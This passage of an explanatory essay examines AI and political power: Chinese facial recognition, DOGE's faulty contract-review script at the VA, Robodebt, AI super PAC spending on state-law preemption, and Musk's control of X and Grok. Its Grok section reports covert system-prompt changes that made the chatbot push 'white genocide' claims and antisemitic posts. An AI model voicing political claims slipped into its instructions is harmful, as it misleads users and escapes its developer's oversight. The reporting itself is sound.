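The system still sometimes fails to prevent or anticipate large gatherings. In November 2022, thousands of people in several cities protested against the government's covid lockdowns after a fire killed ten people in Ürümqi. In 2024, tens of thousands of students began cycling 65 kilometres at night from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng, mostly for fun. The authorities watched them for weeks and were still shocked. Facial recognition is probably least useful for stopping a crowd that forms quickly and has no organisers to arrest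 beforehand, although police can use it to find the participants afterwards.

### Who would keep paying

If AI stopped improving now, the Chinese police would keep almost all of their ability to control unrest. The facial recognition software that reduced unrest in the study dates from before 2020, and the police now have better software.

A collapse in investment would hurt the suppliers, but the police do not need a financial return. They already have the cameras and the databases of faces, and a government that values control could keep a failing supplier in business. A shortage of public money would threaten surveillance more. Weber calls the system costly and labour-intensive, and the state has to replace cameras and pay grid workers.

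A cloud company's leverage depends on its customers needing the service, but facial recognition gives a government power even over people who don't want it, because it only has to be useful to the police. Chinese citizens also cannot switch to another police force or vote out the government that runs it. Voters in a democracy could elect a government that promised to delete the facial recognition database, but that government might find the database useful once it took office and controlled it.

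## An error-prone AI tool and cancelled contracts at the US veterans' department

Facial recognition strengthened the Chinese police because it usually identified people correctly. In March 2025 an engineer gave officials at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) a much less reliable AI tool, and the department later cancelled some of the contracts the tool had flagged. The VA runs 170 hospitals and almost 1,200 clinics for military veterans and pays contractors for work ranging from nursing-home care to boiler maintenance.

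The tool came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led for President Trump. In February Trump had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The Spokesman-Review reported that DOGE wanted the VA to cut 10 per cent of its $67 billion in contracts, the share that DOGE estimated was waste. DOGE had therefore decided how much waste there was before anyone had reviewed the contracts.

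### How the tool judged a contract

Sahil Lavingia, a software entrepreneur with no experience of health care or government, joined DOGE on 17 March and finished the first version of the tool the next day. According to his *DOGE Days*, staff had until then looked up contracts by hand and asked whoever was responsible whether each was necessary. The VA had about 90,000 contracts. Lavingia's script opened each file, sent the text to an OpenAI model and compiled the answers into a spreadsheet. It applied the label "MUNCHABLE" to contracts that could be cancelled.

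The investigative news organisation ProPublica obtained the code and its results and reported on them in June 2025. The code gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words, which usually contain little more than a summary. OpenAI had models that could take in over 50 times as much, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that the VA was already paying for.

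The script put each contract through the model twice, first to extract details such as the supplier and the total value, and then to decide whether the VA could cancel it. The instructions that ProPublica printed included these rules:

| Type of contract | Instruction |
| --- | --- |
| Direct patient care, such as a bedside nurse | Keep |
| Necessary consultants whose work employees could not do | Keep |
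| Audits, safety inspections and accreditation | Keep |
| Work "multiple layers removed" from veterans' care | Cancel |
| Work that employees could easily do, such as call centres and basic IT support | Cancel |
| Diversity programmes | Cancel |

Lavingia didn't tell the model how to recognise a necessary consultant, or how to judge whether the VA had employees to spare. The model flagged more than 500 contracts because VA employees could supposedly do the work. The VA had a hiring freeze at the time, and the administration hoped to cut about 80,000 of its nearly 500,000 staff.

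The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Those values total $37 billion, more than half the value of everything the VA had under contract, so adding them up would have exposed the mistake. Public databases already held the correct figures.

Other errors were harder to spot. The tool flagged contracts for the VA's internet connections because they were several layers removed from patients. It flagged many audits despite the instruction to keep them. One contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients who can't move themselves. The tool entered "not found" in every field for that contract and recommended cancelling it because there was no evidence that the work was essential.

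A newer model that read whole contracts would probably have avoided most of these mistakes, but the instructions were also biased towards cancelling. ProPublica found that the few clarifications Lavingia had added based on past errors all dealt with cases where the tool had flagged too few contracts. He thought a DOGE colleague had probably complained that an earlier version wasn't aggressive enough.

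### What people decided

Lavingia says he gave VA employees the list with the flagged contracts at the top, and that nobody cancelled a contract without human review. He accepts that the tool made mistakes and says VA staff later corrected the contract values. He says he would "never recommend someone run my code and do what it says". The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, defended the exercise as common sense. He said in *VA Shuffles Money from Canceled Contracts* (2025) that the employees responsible for each contract, senior leaders and contracting officials all took part in the decisions.

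The VA's largest round of cancellations came before the tool, which supports them on one important point. In late February the VA secretary, Doug Collins, announced plans to cancel up to 875 contracts, but the department paused them a day later under pressure from Democrats, according to The Hill's *VA reverses course, halts contract cancellations after pressure from Congress*. On 3 March it announced 585 cancellations instead, two weeks before Lavingia started work.

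By June, ProPublica had confirmed that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of the contracts on the tool's list. One was for maintaining a gene-sequencing machine used to develop cancer treatments, and another was for tools to measure and improve nursing care. The true number may be higher because the VA would not publish a full list, but the tool cannot account for most of the nearly 600 cancellations the department had announced.

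It is less clear who made the final decisions, and many VA employees told ProPublica that they couldn't tell. Lavingia wrote that DOGE "had no direct authority" and that agency heads were wise to let it take the blame for unpopular decisions, while the VA stressed its own staff's role. A hospital that wanted to save a contract could therefore appeal to an engineer who had only made a list, to staff whose superiors could overrule them, or to a secretary who emphasized the staff's role.

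### What the watchdogs found

In a letter from the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee (2025), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the VA's inspector general, its internal watchdog, to investigate the cancellations and the use of AI. Their staff had found more than 650 contracts that the VA had ended between 20 January and 30 May. Most seemed to be for services to veterans or for essential operations, including more than 15 for nursing-home care and four for cancer registries.

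The inspector general reported in September 2026 that the VA had ended 435 contracts, worth about $1.1 billion, out of 2,210 reviewed, according to Mordowanec (2026), in *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year*. The other 1,775 had been reinstated or never ended. Some of the 435 were only parts of a larger contract. Officials said the cancellations had done no harm. The 2,210 contracts differ from the tool's list because the senators had asked about everything from January onwards.

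The department had first reported a figure of $120.9 billion, according to *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (Oliverio, 2026). That is almost twice what the VA said all its contracts were worth, so it can't have been the amount saved. Even $1.1 billion overstates the saving if the VA had to pay someone else to do the work, and it is only about a sixth of DOGE's target.

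Heckman (2026) reports in *VA’s contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews* that the watchdog found the VA had generally followed the rules for ending contracts, but that some staff had only hours to do hundreds of reviews. Someone with eight hours to review 200 contracts would have less than two and a half minutes for each. The government may end a contract whenever it judges that to be in its interest, so the VA could have followed the rules even if its reviews were rushed and its reasons were poor.

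DOGE's savings claims were unreliable elsewhere too. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that DOGE had claimed $1.76 billion in savings from a military health contract that had not been cancelled, according to Defense News (2026). The claim was still on DOGE's website in July 2026.

### Who has to justify what

An official who wants to end a contract early normally has to explain why. Once there is a list of contracts to cancel, the people who want to keep a contract must justify it instead, by a deadline someone else has set. The VA had already put staff in this position before Lavingia arrived. An internal email limited each justification to 255 characters, and one employee recalled having a few hours to reply.

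DOGE could have shifted the burden of proof without AI, but AI greatly reduced the work involved. If a specialist needed an hour to find out whether hospitals could manage without a particular contract, checking 2,000 flagged contracts would take one person about a year. Lavingia could have rewritten his instructions and produced another list in far less time. The tool also attached a written reason to every flag, and staff had to answer that reason even when the model had no basis for it, as with the ceiling lifts.

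Whoever runs such a tool also chooses the criteria for judging contracts. Lavingia asked how close each contract was to patient care. A hospital manager might have asked what would stop working first if the contract ended, which would have put the internet connection near the top of the list. Lavingia settled on his test within days, without the consultation that usually precedes a change in government policy. But he didn't fully control the criteria, since the model flagged audits that he had instructed it to spare.

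Authority shifted, but not completely. About four-fifths of the contracts that the inspector general reviewed survived, although some of them may never have been at risk. Employees had to take time from their other work to defend contracts, while DOGE lost almost nothing by flagging one wrongly.

### Robodebt

Australia's government shifted the burden of proof onto hundreds of thousands of people without using AI, in a scheme known as Robodebt. Between 2015 and 2019, its welfare agency compared the earnings benefit claimants reported each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the claimant couldn't explain why, the system divided the yearly income by 26 and treated the person as having earned that amount every fortnight.

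Averaging gives the wrong answer for anyone whose earnings vary. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and correctly claims A$550 a fortnight for the second half. Averaging her earnings over the year makes it look as though she earned A$1,000 in each of those 13 fortnights. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, she seems entitled to only A$100 a fortnight, and the agency sends her a bill for A$5,850 that she doesn't owe.

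To get rid of the debt, she had to find payslips that might be several years old. The agency's staff had usually checked with employers before raising a debt, but Robodebt left this to the claimant.

The Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government agreed to refund the money, cancel the remaining debts and pay A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

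In July 2023 a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging would not be lawful without a change in legislation, but the government went ahead without one. From 2017 a tribunal member repeatedly ruled against debts calculated this way. Those rulings were unpublished and applied only to the claimants concerned. The government did not appeal them, and it kept using the method until late 2019, when it conceded a case in the Federal Court.

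### What AI adds

Robodebt shows that simple arithmetic and official-looking data are enough to shift the burden of proof, and it did far more harm than the VA's tool. But it could only work on numbers. A language model will give an answer, even a poor one, about any text, so officials can now shift the burden of proof in the same way with contracts, grant applications or complaints, which somebody previously had to read. At the VA, the tool's speed mattered more than any claim that it was objective, since Lavingia himself warned people not to trust it blindly.

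AI also makes it harder to challenge mistakes all at once. Robodebt used one formula, so a single court case could discredit it. The VA's tool made different mistakes on different contracts, and proving that ceiling lifts are essential doesn't prove that the internet connection is. But Lavingia wrote his instructions in plain English and published them with Musk's permission, so outsiders who weren't programmers could criticise them. DOGE dismissed him in May 2025 after he gave a magazine interview. He says he had already installed a version of the tool on the VA's own systems, and the VA wouldn't say whether it would keep using it.

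Today's models could read every contract in full and look up its value. They would make far fewer factual mistakes, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as essential and how long staff have to object. Employees might find a more accurate tool harder to argue with, because their managers would have good reason to believe it. The VA's tool ran on a cheap model that was already outdated, so an official who only wants a list of cuts doesn't need better AI or a prosperous AI industry.

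### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue that the developers of certain decision-making tools should have to show that using them is not harmful. By *predictive optimisation* they mean using machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and basing decisions about them on the prediction. Examples include scores for whether a defendant will reoffend or a child is at risk of neglect. They examined eight such uses and made seven objections, which they found applied to all eight:

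- An accurate prediction doesn't show which decision would help.
- The thing measured, such as arrests, differs from the thing that matters, such as crimes.
- The people in the training data differ from the people the tool judges.
- Nobody can predict individual lives very accurately.
- Tools often work worse for some groups, and technical fixes can't fully correct this.
- The people affected have little chance to challenge the decision.
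- People change their behaviour to get a better score.

Neither the VA's tool nor Robodebt fits the definition, because the VA's tool judged contracts and Robodebt calculated past debts without machine learning. Some of the objections still apply. How close something is to a patient is a poor measure of whether patients need it, and both schemes made it hard to object. Robodebt also suggests that the definition is too narrow to cover some of the worst cases.

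The strongest reply is that human decisions have most of these faults too. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared an algorithm with New York judges deciding which defendants to release before trial. It estimated that using the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. If this is right, requiring proof that a tool is harmless, but not that judges are, could leave thousands of people in jail unnecessarily.

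Those figures come from a simulation. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that after a 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consult risk scores, they released slightly more people at first, then drifted back towards their old habits. The bail research still offers a sensible way to settle who is right, by comparing the tool with the people it would replace or advise. The VA could have given 200 contracts to both the model and its own specialists and compared the answers. Lavingia was running real contracts through the tool in his first week, which left little time for such a test.

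## Political spending and the argument from an AI race

Legislators often have to decide how to regulate AI before anyone knows what it will be able to do. AI companies and their investors give them predictions, and a law based on a prediction stays in force even if the prediction is wrong. In the United States, some of these companies and investors have spent tens of millions of dollars on elections, largely to influence whether states may pass their own AI laws.

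### The argument from a race

The usual case for leaving AI companies alone has four steps:

1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, is only a few years away.
2. The first country to build it will gain a lasting economic and military lead.
3. If the United States slows down, China will get there first.
4. Regulation slows companies down, while public money and quick permits speed them up.

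If all four are right, governments should delay regulation but not public support. OpenAI used similar reasoning in October 2025, when it compared China's new electricity generating capacity with America's in a request for tax credits.

The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a technology that might solve almost any problem seems to justify almost any expense or harm. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has defended data centres' effect on the climate by arguing that AGI is the best hope of dealing with climate change. People who promoted earlier technical fixes had to explain how those fixes would work, but people who promote AGI can avoid doing so. The definition of AGI is loose, and OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to define it as AI that could make $100 billion in profit, which measures commercial success more than intelligence.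 The belief that AGI is near also keeps investors paying for data centres, which helps the companies that own them.

The institute cites a precedent from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration spent about $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative. The program promised general advances in AI and drew support from fear of Japan. It failed by its own standards, but the money had already been spent by the time anyone could tell.

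The best reply is that parts of the race argument are true this time. The AI Now Institute relied on a 2025 survey in which 76 per cent of AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The progress of 2026 has made that survey a poor guide to future progress. Chinese developers are also only some months behind the leading American ones, so the competition is real. The objections that AI does not work and that China is far behind are therefore out of date.

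The fourth step still needs its own evidence, because regulations differ greatly in how much they slow companies down. A ban on new data centres would slow American companies a lot, while a duty to publish a safety plan would occupy a few employees. If AGI is near, that strengthens the case for some rules as well as the case for speed.

### What senators heard

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, found three recurring claims in six hearings on AI that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies must lead because their success protects American values. Twenty-one people testified, for 15 hours in all.

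The clearest evidence of influence concerns claims about AI's benefits. In the first hearing, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that his company's tools might one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems could not. In the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, gave curing cancer as an example of AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification. But the largest estimate came from outside industry. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development, put the value of AGI at $14 quadrillion or more.

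The evidence on inevitability is weaker. Leach quotes an Nvidia executive saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker using the same image. But Booker spoke in the first hearing and the executive in the third, so Booker cannot have got the image from the executive's testimony. Blumenthal did say that a pause was not going to happen, but he then compared AI to a gold rush with too few law enforcers, which sounds more like a complaint about missing rules than an argument against them.

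Leach also finds it contradictory that companies call AI unstoppable and yet so fragile that regulation could stall it. The two claims are consistent if AI is bound to be developed somewhere but it is still undecided where, as the race argument assumes. A comment by Rijul Gupta, who runs the AI company DeepMedia, is a bigger problem for that argument. He warned senators against adopting "regulations that China has put in place". If China regulates AI and has still kept close to the United States, regulating AI does not by itself mean losing the race, although Chinese rules may target different things, such as political speech.

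Leach says the witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, but by her own count only ten of the 21 did. Her list also includes professors, news publishers and a state election official. Her method can show which ideas senators and executives shared, but not whether the testimony changed anyone's vote.

One later vote suggests that it did not change much. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, with Blumenthal and Booker in the majority. They could believe that nobody would stop AI and still want states to regulate it.

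### The fight over state laws

Federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, and Congress can also stop states from legislating on a subject at all. Lawyers call this *preemption*. AI companies have a reasonable case for preempting state AI laws. A developer sells the same model in every state, so it may have to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, and voters in California could end up deciding what people in Texas can use. Opponents answer that Congress has passed no general AI law, so blocking state laws would leave almost nothing in their place.

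The moratorium's supporters kept trying after the Senate vote. In November 2025, Republicans in Congress circulated new wording to stop states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December, President Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can sue states and attach conditions to some grants, but cannot repeal state laws.

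The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, has opposed every federal attempt at preemption since then. It argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right about the president. An agency can sometimes override state law, but only by using a power that Congress has given it.

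In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a compromise draft bill in the House. It would block state AI laws for three years and write existing federal AI programmes into law, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. ChatGPT was only six months old three years before the draft appeared, so a three-year block is long by this industry's standards.

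McDaniel (2026) reports in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that by September members of Congress were more willing to regulate AI but unlikely to do it quickly. Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the mixture of state laws to survive, though a federal standard is now possible. After almost a year and a half of attempts, supporters of preemption have an executive order and several drafts but no statute.

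### Who paid

A few weeks after the Senate vote, a group of investors launched Leading the Future, a network of *super PACs*. These are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, provided they do not coordinate with candidates. They must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), but many work with non-profit organisations that can keep their own donors secret.

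Leading the Future wants one national set of AI rules that would override stricter state laws. Its founders spoke of a fund of about $100 million. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the FEC, shows that the main committee had received $50.3 million by the end of 2025. All but about $300,000 came from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The total has since risen to $80.8 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker based on federal filings. Andreessen Horowitz's two founders and the Brockmans account for $75 million of it.

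Public First, on the other side, wants stronger safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an affiliated non-profit, Public First Action. WYSU (2026) reported that the non-profit opposes federal efforts to freeze state laws "without adequate federal safeguards". Public First Action says it has raised more than $80 million in total (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026).

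| Network | Main known donors | Spending on congressional races | Largest sum on one candidate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | Andreessen and Horowitz ($50 million), the Brockmans ($25 million) | $37.6 million in 50 races | $8.2 million against Alex Bores |
| Public First | Anthropic's chief executive and five of its staff ($3.2 million) | $23.3 million in 14 races before the general election | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |

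The figures for Public First come from Citation Needed's *Public First* and omit most of its donors. According to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, Anthropic said that its $20 million could not be used to influence federal elections. In the second quarter of 2026, Public First Action nevertheless passed nearly $10 million to the network's Democratic super PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). If Anthropic's condition held, that money came from donors whom the public cannot identify. The condition also limits election spending less than it seems to, because a non-profit that can pay for its other work with Anthropic's money has more left over for elections.

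Leading the Future is not fully open either. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), it has its own non-profit and routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, a practice that a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules.

Meta has concentrated on the states. It is funding super PACs to shape AI policy in Texas and California, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). An unsigned tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, put the spending of Meta's committees at only $1.9 million by June, with another $65 million in two committees that had spent nothing. Because the tracker is unsigned, it is a weak source and its figures are rough. If they are right, most of Meta's money may serve as a warning. A state legislator who knows about the $45 million in one unused committee might drop a bill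 without Meta buying any advertisements. Hirschman's small trading partners gave way to Germany for a similar reason. But nobody has identified a legislator who dropped a bill for this reason.

### The contest over Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, helped write the state's RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In 2026 he ran for the Democratic nomination in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him, and Public First spent $13.2 million for him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the total the two networks had spent in the primaries at $50.7 million, so this race accounted for more than 40 per cent of it.

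Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another assembly member, who won with 39 per cent of the vote. More was spent supporting Bores than opposing him, whether or not other groups' spending is included. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) includes it and reports $19 million for Bores and $8 million against.

This was a poor test of what money can do, because Lasher was already the favourite and had $10 million of help from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor. Lasher then promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores, whom Leading the Future had spent money to defeat, and told both AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues from them. Bores said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

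Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that these campaigns are partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wants them to expect well-funded opposition if they push for AI rules without the industry's agreement, while Public First wants them to expect support. The signal can work as long as politicians believe the money sways voters, even if it has little effect.

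### The November results

By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries, according to CNBC. Most of these groups back incumbents, who usually win anyway. The network copied this approach from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. The technology critic Molly White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that in 2026 Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

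Leading the Future then avoided most contested seats. By late October, only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge's analysis of FEC records. The network backed only one candidate heavily in November, Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. It spent $5.2 million supporting her, including in the primary, and she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

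Other AI-related political spending was no more successful. A conservative group called Alliance for a Better Future spent about $2 million on Republican Senate candidates in Michigan, Maine and Iowa, all of whom lost, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Public First had a mixed record. A Republican congressman it opposed in Colorado lost, but so did a Republican it supported in Alabama. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

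### Did the money backfire?

Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. *Big Tech’s Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an In These Times opinion article, took a similar view of technology companies' spending in general. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Spending that fails has not necessarily backfired, which would mean that the industry did worse than if it had spent nothing. The best evidence for a backfire is Bores's remark about attention and the nickname in South Carolina, but the nickname was about data centres, which people disliked for separate reasons. Most of the Republicans that either AI network backed in close races lost, but Democrats won both chambers that year, and a national swing explains the losses better than anger at super PACs does. AI was also a minor issue for most voters.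 In a survey that Rogelberg cites, it had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39.

The safest conclusion is that nobody can show that the money decided any important race, and that it did not secure preemption. It may still have bought access to lawmakers, which election results don't measure. Leading the Future spent $10.6 million supporting Democrats, many of whom will be in the majority in January, and even members who would have won without the money may take a donor's call.

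The industry can also afford to spend money on campaigns that lose. The AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million on congressional races, and Leading the Future still has just over $20 million. The five largest builders of data centres were on course to spend more than $800 billion in 2026, about ten thousand times what the super PACs spent. If a friendlier law made that investment worth even 0.1 per cent more, the gain would be $800 million.

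### Who gains from warnings

Predictions of danger, like promises, can help AI companies. The AI Now Institute argues that people who warn of extinction make AI look all-powerful, which attracts investors and users. It says they also encourage the idea that America must keep AI from China. Citation Needed reports that critics suspect Anthropic of supporting policies that would benefit its own business.

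That could plausibly happen in two ways. If safety testing costs every developer $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.2 per cent of it on testing, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million spends all of it. A reputation for caution also helps to sell AI to banks and hospitals. But the effect on start-ups depends on how a law is written. The RAISE Act does little to keep them out, because it covers only the largest developers, including Anthropic. Caution has not always helped Anthropic's business either, since the company lost its Pentagon work because of it.

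A warning or promise about AI can be correct even if the company making it profits. Anthropic might gain from a safety law, which is a good reason to read the law's wording closely but a poor reason to conclude that AI is harmless.

### Laws that outlast the predictions

Josh Vlasto, who helps lead Leading the Future, told CNBC that Congress must act "now and urgently" because the technology is at an early stage. Leach quotes the political theorist Langdon Winner, who made almost the same point for the opposite purpose when he argued that a society has the most choice when a technology first appears, before investment and habit fix the arrangements in place. Both sides are fighting hard over rules for AI because they expect early rules to last.

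If AI stopped improving tomorrow, the race argument would eventually lose much of its force. But a year might pass before anyone could be sure that progress had stopped, and companies could keep promising that the next model would be the important one. A preemption law passed in the meantime would stay in force until both chambers and the president, or two-thirds of each chamber, agreed to repeal it. If the law had an expiry date, like the three-year limit in the June draft, supporters would have to win the argument again to renew it.

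If investors lost their money, Leading the Future would be in trouble, since it depends on the fortunes of four people. Public First would probably suffer too, because many of its known donors work at Anthropic. Meta could keep spending its advertising income. It also already has an audience on its social networks, while a super PAC has to pay for one every time it wants to persuade voters.

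## X, Grok and the ownership of information channels

Elon Musk, like Meta, can reach an audience without paying another company for access. He controls the social network X, formerly Twitter, and the software that chooses which posts its users see. He also controls Grok, a chatbot that answers questions on X, and Starlink, a satellite internet network. Part of his political influence is the kind newspaper owners had long before computers existed.

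### How one person came to control all four

Musk bought Twitter, now X, in October 2022 and founded xAI, the company that makes Grok, the following year. xAI took over X in March 2025. SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, took over xAI in February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026), a prospectus for its stock-market listing. Musk controlled both companies in each takeover. Fortune (2026) reported that the February merger valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion.

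When SpaceX sold shares to the public in June, Musk kept control. The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each, while Class B shares carry ten. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists 8.2 billion Class A and 5.3 billion Class B shares in October, so Class B made up 39 per cent of the shares but carried 87 per cent of the votes. Musk owns most of the Class B shares, which gave him about 82 per cent of all votes after the listing. Class B shareholders also elect most of the board, so he could sell nearly half of the Class B shares, keep a fifth of the company, and still choose most of its directors.

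Musk has much less power at Tesla, where he holds about a fifth of the votes. On 7 December 2026 Tesla and SpaceX ended merger talks because they could not agree on a price. Committees of the two boards had negotiated without Musk, who had a conflict of interest, according to Landymore (2026), in *Talks Fall Apart to Merge Tesla and SpaceX*. Ordinary shareholder protections can still stop him, but they are weakest at the company that owns X and Grok.

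### Turning the feed on and off

In 2023 X let its users choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. The default algorithmic feed reordered those posts, hid some and added others from accounts the user did not follow. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026) tested whether the choice of feed affected people's politics.

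The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, assigned each one at random to the algorithmic or the chronological feed, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. 4,965 people finished. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, and the researchers switched half of them to the chronological feed. They also switched half of the chronological feed's users to the algorithmic one.

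| Change in the share of users who… (percentage points) | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues Republicans stress, such as immigration | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
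| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Turning the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on all of these measures, while turning it off had no significant effect on any of them. Neither change affected which party people supported or how much they disliked the other party. The shift in opinions came mostly from Republicans and independents.

The most likely reason for the difference is that people kept following the accounts they had found through the algorithm. Conservative posts were about 20 per cent more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, while liberal posts were only 3 per cent more common and posts from news organisations were 58 per cent less common. People switched to the algorithmic feed began following conservative activists, and as a result even their chronological feeds would have contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative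 accounts. People switched away from it had chosen whom to follow long before, and they kept seeing the same accounts.

Another possible reason is that people who had chosen the chronological feed were different to begin with. They were older and better educated, and they used X more for news. Adjusting for these traits did not change the result, but the researchers could not measure every trait, such as a desire for control. The estimates are also imprecise because only about 1,200 people had started on the chronological feed. The true effect on views of the Trump investigations could be anywhere from one to ten points.

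The experiment is good evidence that X's feed can change opinions, but not that Musk designed it to do so. He did not endorse Trump until a year after the experiment. Twitter had run an experiment before Musk bought the company, and *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) reported that the feed amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries. The feed's tilt to the right may be a by-product of showing people whatever they respond to.

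An owner who wanted to change how users feel about a political party could probably do so by reordering their feeds. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes an experiment in which a browser extension used a language model to find hostile partisan posts in people's X feeds and move them up or down. After ten days, this had changed how the 1,256 participants felt about the other party. The researchers could only reorder the feeds of volunteers who installed the extension, whereas X's engineers could change the feed for every user.

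### Changing Grok's instructions

A *system prompt* is a set of instructions that a developer adds to every conversation with its chatbot, usually hidden from the user. At about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the prompt for the Grok account that replies to posts on X. For several hours Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. One user had asked for a baseball player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

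xAI called the change unauthorised and admitted that it had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", as Gizmodo reported. The company said that someone had got round its review process for prompts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It promised to publish its prompts, tighten its checks and monitor Grok around the clock. It did not name the person responsible. Musk had earlier accused South African politicians of "openly pushing for genocide of white people", SpaceDaily noted, but nobody has shown that he ordered the change. The Decoder (2025) pointed out that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February.

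In July xAI itself had added an instruction that Grok should not shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Grok then produced antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed the instruction, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). A developer can evidently change a chatbot's political answers for everyone within hours, but may not be able to predict the new answers. People noticed both episodes quickly because the results were so crude. A slight change in which sources or arguments a chatbot tends to use would be much harder to notice.

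### An encyclopedia written by Grok

Grok also writes Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025 as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. Other AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times by March 2026, so some people read its version of events without visiting it. Many articles closely follow Wikipedia's, but *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) found signs that Grok had rewritten 93 per cent of articles on controversial subjects, compared with 56 per cent of articles overall.

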